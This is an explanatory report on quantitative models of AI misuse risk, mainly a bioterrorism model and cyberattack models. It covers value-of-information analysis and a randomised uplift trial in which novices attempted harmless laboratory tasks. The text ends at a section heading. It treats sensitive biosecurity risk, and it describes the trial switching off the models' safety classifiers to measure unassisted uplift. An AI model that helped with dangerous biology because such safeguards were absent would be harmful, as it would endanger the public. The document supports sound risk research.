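# Which numbers in AI misuse risk models research can narrow

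## The numbers that go into a misuse risk model

A misuse risk model estimates how much harm people will do by misusing artificial intelligence (AI). It combines the frequency of attacks, the share that succeed and the severity of the results. Each uncertain number in the model is called a parameter. Nuclear regulators and banks have long used similar calculations, but they are new for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as still in its infancy.

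Misuse risk models multiply numbers together because some harms are too rare to count. An analyst can estimate next year's road deaths from last year's, but no terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, so that risk has no past figure to start from. The analyst can instead break the event into steps that must all happen, look for evidence on each step, and multiply the estimates. For example, there are good data on how many graduates there are, and an experiment could measure how many of them can carry out a difficult laboratory procedure.

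AI companies already test whether their systems can help with dangerous biology. These tests measure what a system can do, but a decision about releasing it needs an estimate of harm. Murray and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, point out that company safety frameworks set thresholds for capability and so leave out who would attack, what they would attack and how the damage would come about. They also argue that numerical forecasts are easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. Anyone can check a forecast of a tenfold increase in damages against the following year's losses, but a forecast of "significant" damages is hard to check.

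All such models use two concepts, baseline and uplift. The baseline is the value of a parameter, or of the whole risk, without help from the AI system being assessed. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a task when they have access to the system, compared with having only the tools they already use. If 1% of people succeed with a search engine and 11% with the AI system, the uplift is 10 percentage points.

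### Six factors for one kind of attack

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a model of this kind, built for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance. It covers the release of an engineered virus by individuals or groups of at most five, acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. An attack counts as an epidemic if it causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. The model excludes states, larger groups and non-contagious agents such as anthrax, so Righetti treats its results as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

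The formula is a product of six factors:

expected deaths per year = actors × laboratory success × operational success × radicalisation × escalation × deaths per epidemic

Righetti works out the first four factors separately for people with doctorates in laboratory ("wet lab") biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everybody else, then adds the three groups together.

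The number of **actors** is the number of people in each group who could also pay for the equipment. To estimate it for STEM graduates, Righetti starts with the 435,000 STEM degrees that American universities award each year. He multiplies by 25 to include older cohorts still of working age, a factor he lowered because their classes were smaller and skills fade. He then multiplies by 0.6 for the share with enough money and by 3.5 to go from the United States to the world. The result is about 23 million, which he rounds to 20 million.

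**Laboratory success.** Suppose a person has the equipment and nobody interferes. This factor is the chance that he or she manages to make a known virus about as difficult as influenza. Righetti's interviewees disagreed sharply. Some thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside his or her own speciality, others that most novices could manage with online resources. He settles on 20% for the doctorates, with a 90% interval of 5% to 50%, and 1% for STEM graduates, with an interval of 0.1% to 4%. (A 90% interval is the range that an estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value.)

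A seventh quantity, perseverance, is part of this factor. From past plots and a survey of experts and forecasters, Righetti infers that about half of would-be attackers give up with each doubling of the time required. Of those who put in one month, about 32% would last three months and 8% would last a year. An AI system that helped only the most persistent novices would therefore add few successes.

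**Operational success.** A person who could make the virus under ideal conditions may still fail outside them, because suppliers screen orders, the police notice, or the improvised laboratory does not work. Righetti defines this factor as the chance of operational success among people who have already succeeded in the laboratory. A novice who succeeds there is probably more able and more determined than the average novice, so using the average novice's chance of operational success would understate the risk.

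**Radicalisation**, or the intent rate, is the share of a population that would seriously try to carry out the attack in a given year. Righetti counts an attempt as serious if it involves at least one month of sustained effort, which excludes people who only say in a survey that humanity deserves a plague. He puts the rate at 0.3 per million for people with biology doctorates and a tenth of that for STEM graduates, because he thinks biologists are more aware of the option and more likely to expect success.

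**Escalation.** Most releases of most viruses would die out before spreading widely. Righetti multiplies a 40% chance that a suitable known virus exists, a 50% chance that the attacker identifies it and an 80% chance that the outbreak then spreads widely. The result is 16%, which he rounds up to about 20%.

**Deaths.** Righetti bases the death toll of a deliberate epidemic on natural pandemics, using about 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, with an interval from 0.1 million to 10 million.

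### Adding AI and multiplying through

In Righetti's hypothetical AI scenario, a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of STEM graduates able to complete the laboratory work within three months by 10 percentage points, and expert judges rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. He then raises laboratory success from 1% to 11% for STEM graduates, doubles it for people with doctorates, and raises it tenfold for everybody else. He also doubles the intent rate in the two less qualified groups, because an easier attack might tempt more people. He leaves operational success unchanged because he assumes that two effects roughly cancel: better plans would raise it, but the people reaching that stage would be less exceptional than before.

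The table shows his point values, with an arrow where AI changes them, and his rating of the available evidence. The last row is the product of the first five factors.

| Factor | Biology doctorates | STEM bachelors | Everybody else | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | High |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% | Low |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% | Medium |
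| Intent rate, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 | Low |
| Escalation into an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Low |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | High |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.04% → 0.87% | 0.01% → 0.26% | |

At baseline, 20% of the 150,000 people with doctorates could make the virus, and 67% of those 30,000 would also get past the operational obstacles, which leaves about 20,000. At 0.3 attackers per million people per year, this group produces 0.006 capable attackers a year. One release in five becomes an epidemic, so the group's risk is 0.12% a year. Adding the other two groups brings the baseline to about 0.17% a year, or one epidemic in roughly 600 years. With AI, the total for all three groups is about 1.4% a year.

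Righetti reports slightly lower figures, 0.15% at baseline and 1.05% with AI, because he ran a Monte Carlo simulation instead of multiplying single values. The simulation draws a value for every parameter from its range, multiplies the draws and repeats this 100,000 times. His figures are the medians of the results. The 90% intervals are wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% at baseline and from 0.15% to 12.75% with AI. GovAI's web summary of the same work, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, presents 0.1% and 0.6% as Righetti's figures, but these match the medians of the eleven outside reviewers' estimates.

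The row for operational success needs a correction before anyone reuses it. In his summary table Righetti labels it as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", and he repeats the label in the overview of his appendix. In the body of the report, nearly the same numbers (65%, 26% and 26%) appear as success rates. The detailed appendix on this factor has no overall figure that would settle the matter, but arithmetic does. If 67% of biologists and 33% of the others were caught, the AI scenario would come to 2.4% a year, more than twice the simulated median, and 2.8 million people would be capable of the attack where Righetti counts 981,000. Read as success rates, the numbers fit much better. They fit best with 26% in place of 33% for the two less qualified groups, which yields 0.16% and 1.1%. (In the text beside the table Righetti mentions 50% for the novices, and that fits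 worse.)

A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths is 3,750 expected deaths a year, but Righetti's figure is 2,000, rising to 14,000 with AI. This is probably because 2.5 million is a mean and 2,000 is a median. He uses lognormal curves, which are lopsided, for most parameters. A lognormal curve that runs from 0.1 million to 10 million deaths has a median of 1 million, but a few enormous epidemics pull its mean up to about 2.7 million. He values the additional 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year, using the American government's figure of roughly $8.75 million per life.

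### What drives the result

In Righetti's simulation, the 150,000 biologists account for about 70% of the risk at baseline, though they make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model. With AI, STEM graduates account for over 60% of the risk. The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups with a lower intent rate.

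The hypothetical trial's direct result, the rise from 1% to 11% among STEM graduates, accounts for about a third of the increase in risk. On its own, it raises the risk from 0.17% to 0.57%. The assumed gains for the other two groups bring it to 0.81%. Doubling the intent rate adds the remaining 0.57 points, and no laboratory trial could test that assumption. Righetti's simulations show the same interaction. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only laboratory success among STEM graduates rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their intent rate rises, to one per million, but they exceed 100,000 if both rise.

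Because the model multiplies its factors, an error in one changes the answer by the same proportion, and the intent rate appears to contain a large error. In the body of the report, Righetti uses attempts on American presidents as a comparison, at a rate of 32 per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. In his appendix, the same 32 plots, spread over the adult population since the Second World War, come to one per 400 million. He seems to have counted the 32 twice. The appendix also ends with an overall intent rate of one in a billion, with a 90% interval of one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. The rate he uses for STEM graduates, one in 33 million, is about 30 times higher and lies outside that interval. The appendix may be left over from an earlier draft. If the lower rate were right and the other groups' rates fell in proportion, the baseline would drop from one epidemic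 in 600 years to one in about 17,000.

The evidence ratings measure something different from the width of the intervals. Righetti rates the evidence on deaths as high, because historians and epidemiologists have documented many pandemics, yet his interval for deaths spans a factor of 100. He rates the evidence on escalation as low, but that interval spans only a factor of four. He also rates the evidence on laboratory success among STEM graduates as low, and that interval spans a factor of 40. A narrow interval around a number with weak evidence may only mean that the estimator was confident.

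### The same structure for cybercrime

In SaferAI's models of cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues multiply four factors: the number of attackers of a given type, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They split the probability of success into the tactics an attack requires, each with its own chance of working, and measure damage in dollars. They ask experts for a most likely value and an interval for every parameter, then, like Righetti, run a Monte Carlo simulation. Their baseline is an attacker who uses little or no AI.

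The two structures translate into each other fairly easily. Multiplying Righetti's number of actors by his intent rate gives the number of attempts per year, which SaferAI gets by multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts per attacker. His laboratory, operational and escalation factors together make up a probability of success.

| Question | GovAI model of bioterrorism | SaferAI models of cyberattack |
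|---|---|---|
| How many attempts per year? | Actors × intent rate | Actors × attempts per actor |
| How many succeed? | Laboratory × operational success × escalation | Success across the required tactics |
| How bad is a success? | Deaths per epidemic | Damage in dollars per attack |

The two subjects differ most in the first row. A criminal gang may attack hundreds of companies in a year and leave victims who report it, so researchers can hope to observe the number of attempts per actor. Righetti's point values imply that two or three people worldwide start a serious attempt each year. Nearly all of them would fail, and many would leave no public trace.

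### Three kinds of uncertainty

Righetti writes that some of the uncertainty in his model may be irreducible. "Irreducible" covers two situations that call for different responses, and neither is simply a lack of data.

Some uncertainty shrinks with more data. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty in what we know. Laboratory success is the clearest case. Researchers can recruit STEM graduates, give half of them an AI system, set everyone a safe task of comparable difficulty, and count how many in each group finish. Adding participants narrows the interval around the estimated success rate. A study that would narrow an interval still may not be worth paying for. That depends on its value of information, which is how much a decision is expected to improve if the result is known first.

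Other uncertainty is aleatory, meaning that it comes from chance. Someone who knew that the annual risk of an epidemic was exactly 0.15% still could not predict which year it would happen, or whether it would kill 100,000 people or 10 million. Much of the spread in Righetti's figure for deaths is of this kind, which explains how a parameter can have good evidence and a very wide interval. More data would give a more precise distribution of deaths, but would not make the toll of the next epidemic easier to predict.

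Chance also limits what we can learn by waiting. The probability of a decade without an epidemic is 98.5% if the risk is 0.15% a year, and 90% if it is 1.05% a year. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore be almost as likely at the higher risk as at the lower one.

Some facts are definite, but no feasible, lawful and ethical study could establish them. The decisive test of whether a particular virus would spread among people today would be to release it. Finding out how many people would attempt mass murder if the means were easier would require watching millions of people who have done nothing wrong, or putting the means within their reach. Statisticians would still call this uncertainty epistemic, because knowing the answers would remove it.

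Which numbers fall into this last category depends partly on who is doing the research. Righetti expects the intent rate to be harder to narrow than his other parameters, but he notes that government agencies with access to private information may have more options. For example, an intelligence service can lawfully hold files on foiled plots that a university will never see. A single parameter can also span more than one category. For operational success, authorised testers can measure how often suppliers stop a suspicious order, but no researcher can enrol real attackers in a study to measure what share of them the police would catch.

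## How to tell which unknown is worth studying

Funders of misuse research could pay for an uplift trial, tests of a safeguard, or a search for records of foiled plots. Value-of-information analysis is a way to estimate what a study is worth before running it. The analyst lists the decision-maker's options, works out the payoff from each option under every possible value of the unknowns, and assigns each value a probability.

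*Value of Information* (Jackson, Presanis and colleagues, 2019) credits Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer with the first detailed account of the method. Health economists have since developed it much further, because health services must often choose between paying for a new treatment now and waiting for another trial. Despite the number of published papers, its use in real decisions remains limited, partly because it has a reputation for being complex and hard to interpret, according to *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020), a guide for a task force of the health economics society ISPOR.

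### Perfect, partial and sample information

Let θ stand for all the unknowns and NB(d, θ) for the net benefit of decision d if the unknowns have those values. Someone who must decide on current evidence, and who cares only about the average outcome, picks the decision with the highest expected net benefit. The uncertainty in that benefit doesn't affect this choice, but it does matter when deciding whether to gather more evidence first.

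Jackson and colleagues state the definitions as reductions in expected loss. Written as gains, they are:

EVPI = E{max NB(d, θ)} − max E{NB(d, θ)}

EVPPI(φ) = E{max E[NB(d, θ) | φ]} − max E{NB(d, θ)}

EVSI(y) = E{max E[NB(d, θ) | y]} − max E{NB(d, θ)}

E is the expected value, max picks the best available decision, and the vertical bar means "given". The last term in all three lines is the payoff from choosing now. The first term is the average payoff from choosing after learning something. For the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), the decision-maker learns the value of every unknown. For the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI), they learn the exact value of one parameter, φ. For the expected value of sample information (EVSI), they learn one study's result, y, which may be misleading.

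None of these quantities can be negative, because a decision-maker can ignore new information. They can easily be zero, because information has no value for a decision if the same option is best after every possible result. Fenwick and colleagues stress that a decision can be quite certain even when its outcome is very uncertain, because every plausible outcome may favor the same choice.

Five runs of a simulation comparing three treatments illustrate the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). Treatment Y has the best average, 13 units of health per patient, but another treatment does better in three of the five runs. Someone who could pick the best treatment in each run would average 15 units, so the EVPI is 2 units per patient. With 100 patients a year for five years, and some discounting of later years, this comes to 943 units. If each unit is a year of healthy life valued at $50,000,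 the total is about $47 million, and a research programme that costs more than this cannot pay for itself.

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the most that research could be worth, since no real study removes all uncertainty. Fenwick and colleagues therefore recommend calculating it first. If it is less than research would cost, the analysis can stop. If it is more, the next step is to calculate the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) for particular parameters, and then the expected value of sample information (EVSI) for particular studies. The best study design has the highest expected net benefit of sampling, which is its EVSI minus its cost.

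The step from one patient to 500 also matters for AI, because information is worth more if it informs many decisions. Fenwick and colleagues warn that results can depend heavily on how long a decision is assumed to stay relevant, and that authors often assume 10 to 20 years without clear justification. The period may be much shorter in AI. An uplift trial of one system loses much of its relevance when a stronger system comes out, whereas a good estimate of the intent rate could inform decisions about several generations of systems.

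### A safeguard with two unknowns

Suppose a company is considering a safeguard that would cost $6 billion and avert harm worth $10 billion × U × R. U is the uplift from the company's AI system and R is the intent rate, each as a multiple of its expected value. U is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8, R is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9, and the two are independent. All the figures are hypothetical. The table shows the net gain from installing the safeguard, in billions of dollars. Not installing it gains nothing.

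| | R = 0.1 | R = 1.9 | Average over R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0.2 | −5.8 | −2.2 | −4 |
| U = 1.8 | −4.2 | +28.2 | +12 |
| Average over U | −5 | +13 | +4 |

On current evidence, the company should install the safeguard, because the expected gain is $4 billion. That gain comes entirely from the case in which uplift and intent are both high. In the other three cases, the company would be better off without the safeguard.

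If the company could learn both values first, it would install the safeguard only in that case. It would then gain $28.2 billion a quarter of the time, or $7.05 billion on average, so the EVPI is $3.05 billion.

Now suppose the company could learn only U. If U were low, installing would lose $4 billion on average, so the company would not install. If U were high, it would install and gain $12 billion. The average of zero and $12 billion is $6 billion, which is $2 billion better than acting now, so the EVPPI of U is $2 billion. The same calculation for R uses the bottom row. The company would gain nothing half the time and $13 billion the other half, which averages $6.5 billion and gives an EVPPI of $2.5 billion.

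By this measure, the intent rate is the better subject for research. But no study will reveal either number exactly. Suppose an uplift trial would identify the true value of U 80% of the time. After a "low" result, the expected value of U would be 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.52. The safeguard would avert $5.2 billion of harm, less than its cost, so the company would drop it. After a "high" result, the expected value would be 1.48 and the safeguard would produce a net gain of $8.8 billion. The two results are equally likely, so the company's average gain would be $4.4 billion. The trial's EVSI is therefore $0.4 billion, a fifth of the EVPPI for U.

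Suppose also that the best feasible study of intent would be right only 55% of the time. A "low" result would reduce the expected value of R from 1 to 0.91. The safeguard would still avert an expected $9.1 billion for $6 billion, so the company would install it, as it would after a "high" result. The study is worth nothing because neither result would change the decision.

The parameter with the higher EVPPI therefore has the less valuable study. This will often be a danger with misuse risk, where some of the most influential numbers are also the hardest to measure. By the same arithmetic, a "low" result changes the company's decision only if the study is right more than 75% of the time for U, or more than about 72% for R. The threshold is slightly lower for R, the intent parameter, but that doesn't help if nobody can design a study that meets it.

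### Changing the cost of the safeguard

If the safeguard costs $1.5 billion instead of $6 billion, the expected gain from acting now rises to $8.5 billion. The safeguard averts an average of $2 billion of harm if uplift is low and $18 billion if it is high, both more than it costs. The company therefore installs it either way, and the EVPPI of U falls from $2 billion to zero, even though the two possible values of uplift are as far apart as before and the evidence on it is as poor.

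The EVPPI of R falls to $0.25 billion. It stays above zero because, with low intent, the safeguard would avert only $1 billion of harm, which is less than it costs.

A parameter with zero EVPPI can still be worth learning in combination with others. At a cost of $1.5 billion, learning U and R together is worth $0.325 billion, more than the $0.25 billion for R alone. If the company learned that intent was low, it would also want to know about uplift, since high uplift would make the safeguard just worth its cost.

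On current evidence, the company would reject a safeguard that costs $25 billion. It would still reject it after learning only that uplift was high, or only that intent was high, because neither fact alone raises the averted harm above $19 billion. Each parameter therefore has an EVPPI of zero on its own. Learning both is worth $2.3 billion, because the safeguard averts $34.2 billion in harm if both are high.

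At the original cost of $6 billion, the two parameters overlap instead. Their EVPPIs add up to $4.5 billion, but learning both is worth only $3.05 billion. Once the company knows R, learning U as well adds only $0.55 billion. Because individual EVPPIs can't simply be summed, Fenwick and colleagues recommend calculating EVPPI for a whole group of parameters wherever one study would inform all of them, as a trial that measured both laboratory work and attack planning would.

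### Where the spread in the bioterrorism model comes from

It is also possible to ask how much of a model's uncertainty comes from each factor, without bringing in any decision. For a product of lognormal factors this takes only a few lines. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and if the factors are independent, the variances of the logarithms add. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread.) If w is the upper end of a factor's 90% interval divided by the lower end, then the factor contributes in proportion to (ln w)². The width of the product's own interval is:

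width = exp √[(ln w₁)² + (ln w₂)² + …]

Two factors that each span a tenfold range therefore give a product that spans about 26-fold, not 100-fold, because both are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once. The rule also means that wide factors account for most of the product's range, so removing a narrow factor barely changes that range.

The shares and widths below are new calculations from Righetti's published intervals, which he does not do himself. He uses lognormal curves for actors and deaths. For the other four factors he uses beta curves, which approximate lognormal ones but cannot go above 100%. The calculation here treats all six factors as lognormal. The table gives baseline results for the annual chance that a member of each group causes an epidemic.

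| Factor | Biology doctorates: interval | Share of spread | STEM bachelors: interval | Share of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 40,000–400,000 | 15% | 10–40 million | 5% |
| Laboratory success | 5–50% | 15% | 0.1–4% | 32% |
| Operational success | 40–100% | 2% | 10–70% | 9% |
| Intent rate, per million per year | 0.03–3 | 61% | 0.003–0.3 | 50% |
| Escalation | 10–40% | 6% | 10–40% | 5% |
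| Width of the resulting interval | about 360-fold | | about 675-fold | |

Righetti's own results offer one check on the rule. He puts the annual chance of an attack by someone with a biology doctorate, before escalation, at between 0.02% and 6%. The upper bound is 300 times the lower, and the rule gives 303 times.

In both groups, the intent rate accounts for at least half of the spread. Knowing exactly how often STEM graduates succeed in the laboratory, which no trial could establish, would narrow that group's interval from 675-fold to about 215-fold. Knowing the intent rate exactly would instead narrow it to about 100-fold.

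Righetti's intervals for the three groups combined allow a similar estimate for the AI scenario. The annual likelihood of an epidemic runs from 0.15% to 12.75%, an 85-fold range. The number of people capable of the attack, which combines actors, laboratory success and operational success, runs from 206,000 to 4.87 million, a range of about 24-fold. It accounts for about 51% of the spread in the annual likelihood. Someone who knew all three factors exactly would still face an interval of about 23-fold, or very roughly 0.2% to 5% a year. At baseline, knowing them exactly would narrow the interval from 70-fold to about 23-fold.

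The figure of 23 is probably too low. The total is a sum over three groups rather than a single product, and the groups that gain the most capable people have lower intent rates than the biologists. When the number of capable people rises, their average intent therefore tends to fall, which makes the uncertainty about intent look smaller than it is. A perfect census, perfect uplift trials and perfect tests of the operational obstacles would still leave more than an order of magnitude of uncertainty about the likelihood, mostly from intent and less from escalation.

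The uncertainty in expected deaths is harder to divide among the model's inputs. A 100-fold interval for deaths per epidemic should widen the baseline result to about 530-fold, but Righetti reports 146 to 35,000 deaths a year, which is 240-fold. He may have used a narrower distribution for deaths in the simulation than the one in his summary. If the 100-fold interval is right, deaths per epidemic account for about half of the spread in annual deaths, and some of that half is due to chance, which no study could remove.

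### Why a large share of the spread can be worth little

There is one kind of decision for which the share of the spread and the EVPPI are the same thing. Suppose the task is simply to publish an estimate of some quantity α, and the penalty for error grows with the square of the error. Jackson and colleagues show that the formula for EVPPI then becomes:

EVPPI(φ) = var(α) − E[var(α | φ)]

This is the expected reduction in variance from learning φ. The paper applies this measure to a model that estimates how many people in Britain have HIV, focusing on men who have sex with men in London, to find which additional data would make the estimates more precise. To compare the gain in precision with the cost of a survey, someone must say how much a given reduction in variance is worth, for example what they would pay to halve the variance.

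The shares in the table above are therefore EVPPIs for someone who wants only the best estimate of the logarithm of the annual risk. For a company considering a safeguard, by contrast, a bad estimate does no harm if it still leads to the right decision.

In the example with two unknowns, uplift alone causes about 33% of the variance in averted harm, intent alone causes 41%, and their combination causes the remaining 26%. These shares don't depend on what the safeguard costs, but the EVPPI of uplift does. It is $2 billion when the safeguard costs $6 billion and zero when the safeguard costs $1.5 billion.

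Righetti estimates the additional harm from AI at $100 billion a year, with an interval from $10 billion to $1 trillion. A safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and removed half of that harm would prevent at least $5 billion of harm a year anywhere in the interval, so research that narrowed the interval would almost never change the decision to adopt it. If the same safeguard cost $50 billion a year, the decision would depend on whether the harm was above or below $100 billion, and the research could be very valuable.

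The value of studying an unknown depends on the kind of choice as well as the cost. Suppose a company has already decided to install one of two safeguards that cost the same, and wants to know which is better. The intent rate multiplies the benefit of both, so learning it cannot change which one is better. Its EVPPI for this choice is zero, although it causes half or more of the spread in the likelihood of an attack. The company needs to know which safeguard stops more misusers. That parameter could have a narrow interval and contribute little to the total spread, yet still determine which safeguard the company should choose. Fenwick and colleagues note that, in general, the parameters with the highest EVPPI need not be the most uncertain ones.

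For this reason, nobody can calculate EVPPIs from Righetti's model as it stands. He says his report is meant to inform high-stakes decisions but doesn't address them itself, and he leaves a full sensitivity analysis to future work. To calculate EVPPIs, an analyst would have to add a list of possible measures, with the cost of each and its effect on each factor in the model.

The computing would then be fairly easy. The traditional method fixes the parameter at one value, reruns the simulation, and repeats this for many values. Jackson and colleagues extend a faster method that needs only one set of simulation runs. The analyst works out the net benefit of every option in every run, then fits a curve for each option that predicts its net benefit from the parameter alone. For each run, the analyst picks the option with the highest predicted net benefit. The EVPPI is the average of those highest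 predictions minus the expected net benefit of the best option on current evidence. The analyst would start from Righetti's 100,000 draws for each scenario.

Modellers are often tempted to fix a parameter at a single value when they have almost no evidence about it. As Fenwick and colleagues point out, this is equivalent to claiming to know the parameter with certainty, and the analysis will then wrongly assign no value to studying it. Righetti's assumption that AI doubles the intent rate among the less qualified groups, for example, needs a wide distribution.

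### When the unknowns depend on each other

All the arithmetic so far has treated the factors as independent, but some of them probably are not. Righetti's interviewees suggested that people who expect to succeed are more likely to try, which would link laboratory success to the intent rate. He mentions modelling this link formally as future work. He accounts for another link by assuming a higher rate of operational success for people who have already succeeded in the laboratory. That corrects the central estimate but does not allow for the possibility that if one estimate is too low, the other probably is too.

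Positive dependence of this second kind widens the total spread, because the variance of a sum includes twice the covariance of each pair of terms. For STEM graduates at baseline, a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of laboratory success and the intent rate would widen the interval for annual risk from 675-fold to about 2,200-fold. The shares in the table would also be harder to interpret, because part of the spread would belong to both factors.

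The same dependence makes research on the easier factor more informative, because a laboratory trial would also give indirect evidence about intent. With a correlation of 0.5, knowing the laboratory success factor exactly would narrow the 2,200-fold interval to about 130-fold, compared with 215-fold under independence. This holds only if the correlation is real, and evidence for its size would have to come from outside the trial.

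How much of the uncertainty comes from intent also depends on whether errors in the three groups' estimates are correlated. Righetti's interval for the yearly chance of an attack spans a factor of 300 for biology doctorates alone but only 80 for all three groups together, from 0.1% to 8%. The combined interval can be so much narrower only if the simulation draws the groups' values more or less independently, so that a high intent rate in one group often coincides with a low one in another. But the main sources of error about intent would probably affect all the groups. For instance, public records may miss most foiled plots, or a widely reported attack may inspire imitators. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the combined interval would be about as wide as those of the single groups, and a larger share of its width would come from intent.

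Dependence between parameters can raise or lower the value of information. In the example of the $6 billion safeguard, suppose that uplift and intent are always high together or low together, perhaps because news of a very helpful AI system would tempt more people to try. Each still has even odds of being high. The safeguard then averts either $34.2 billion or $0.2 billion, and the expected gain from acting immediately rises from $4 billion to $11.2 billion. Learning either number reveals the other, so each has an EVPPI of $2.9 billion. Suppose instead that one is always high when the other is low. The safeguard then averts at most $3.8 billion, so the company should never pay $6 billion for it, and both EVPPIs are zero. An analyst who gave each parameter the right interval but ignored their dependence would report EVPPIs of $2 billion and $2.5 billion in both cases.

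## Uplift trials and the chance that an attempt succeeds

Uplift trials can narrow the estimate of laboratory success if researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI. People who choose to use AI may be more skilled or more determined than those who do not. Random assignment keeps such differences from systematically favoring either group.

The early studies tested planning on paper. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published a study by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest in which small teams planned hypothetical biological attacks with or without a chatbot. Expert judges found no significant difference between the plans. The chatbots tested are now several generations old, and a plan is no evidence that its author could carry it out.

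Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest public trial in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Righetti, who built the GovAI model, was one of the paper's two senior authors.

### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. They came to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five harmless tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, so they had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones,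 and learn to use the equipment.

The trial randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off, so the trial measured how much the models help without them. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were assigned to a group. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

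The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three. The table combines that result with the success rates for single tasks, which Active Site published in its own summary.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
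|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

AI seems to have helped most with cell culture, where the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average and with fewer attempts. The difference in success rates falls just short of statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059). It is significant among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions (80% versus 63%), but participants decided how often to attend after they were assigned to groups, so random assignment no longer ensures that the two groups are comparable.

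Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the comparison group. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a participant who completes a late step has usually completed all the earlier ones, so one able person can raise the count for many steps. In a statistical model of progress through the steps, the probability that AI helped is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

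### What the result excludes

The hypothetical trial in Righetti's scenario finds a gain of 10 percentage points. The observed difference in the Active Site trial was minus 1.4 points, and the textbook formula puts a 95% interval of about minus 9 to plus 6 points around it. That formula is unreliable with only nine successes. The score method, which copes better with small counts, gives about minus 10 to plus 7. (These intervals, like the exact calculations below, are new and use the published counts.)

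An exact test avoids the approximation. It assumes that AI adds 10 points, then sums the probabilities of all results at least as inconsistent with that assumption as the observed one. Because the baseline success rate is unknown, the test computes this sum for every possible value and takes the largest, which is below 1%. A 10-point gain is therefore very unlikely for these participants, tasks and models. If AI had raised success from 6.6% to 16.6%, about 18 of the 153 participants should have completed the core tasks, twice as many as did.

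A doubling, from 6.6% to about 13%, remains possible because it is inside the score interval. Hong and colleagues report that the AI group was 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Fisher's exact method gives a wider range, with an odds ratio between 0.15 and 3.8, so by that measure even a tripling is possible. The method takes the total of nine successes as given and uses only how they divide between the groups. It therefore leaves out the main evidence against a 10-point gain, which is how few people succeeded in total.

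Hong and colleagues analysed all five tasks together to extract more information from the data. Their model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so a well-measured effect on one task informs the estimate for another. It also allows for differences in ability between participants. For a typical task of this kind, it estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the figure is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, evidently the source of Active Site's public range of "0.69x to 2.4x".

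These estimates are more precise than the raw comparison, but they depend on decisions the researchers made after the trial. They also rely heavily on the easier tasks, which provide more data because many people succeeded at them. DNA assembly and virus production stopped most participants. If AI helps with the easier tasks but not the hard ones, an average across tasks will overstate its effect on the whole job.

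People who succeed at one task are more likely to succeed at another, so it would also be wrong to cube 1.42 and conclude that AI triples the chance of completing all three. In the internet group, 18% managed DNA assembly and 12% managed virus production. If those successes had been independent, about 2% would have managed both, but 6.6% did. In the AI group, independence would have given about 3%, and 5.2% managed both. This supports Righetti's assumption that people who succeed in the laboratory are more capable than average and so have a better chance at the next stage. A misuse model that multiplied the average success rates for each step would therefore understate the risk.

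The internet group's results may be as useful to modellers as the comparison between groups. Five of its 76 participants succeeded, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 2.2% to 14.7% for the success rate. Most novices cannot do even a simplified version of the laboratory work in eight weeks of half-days, contrary to what some of Righetti's interviewees thought. In his reflections on the trial, published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, Righetti counts this baseline as one of the trial's two main contributions.

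### How many participants a trial needs

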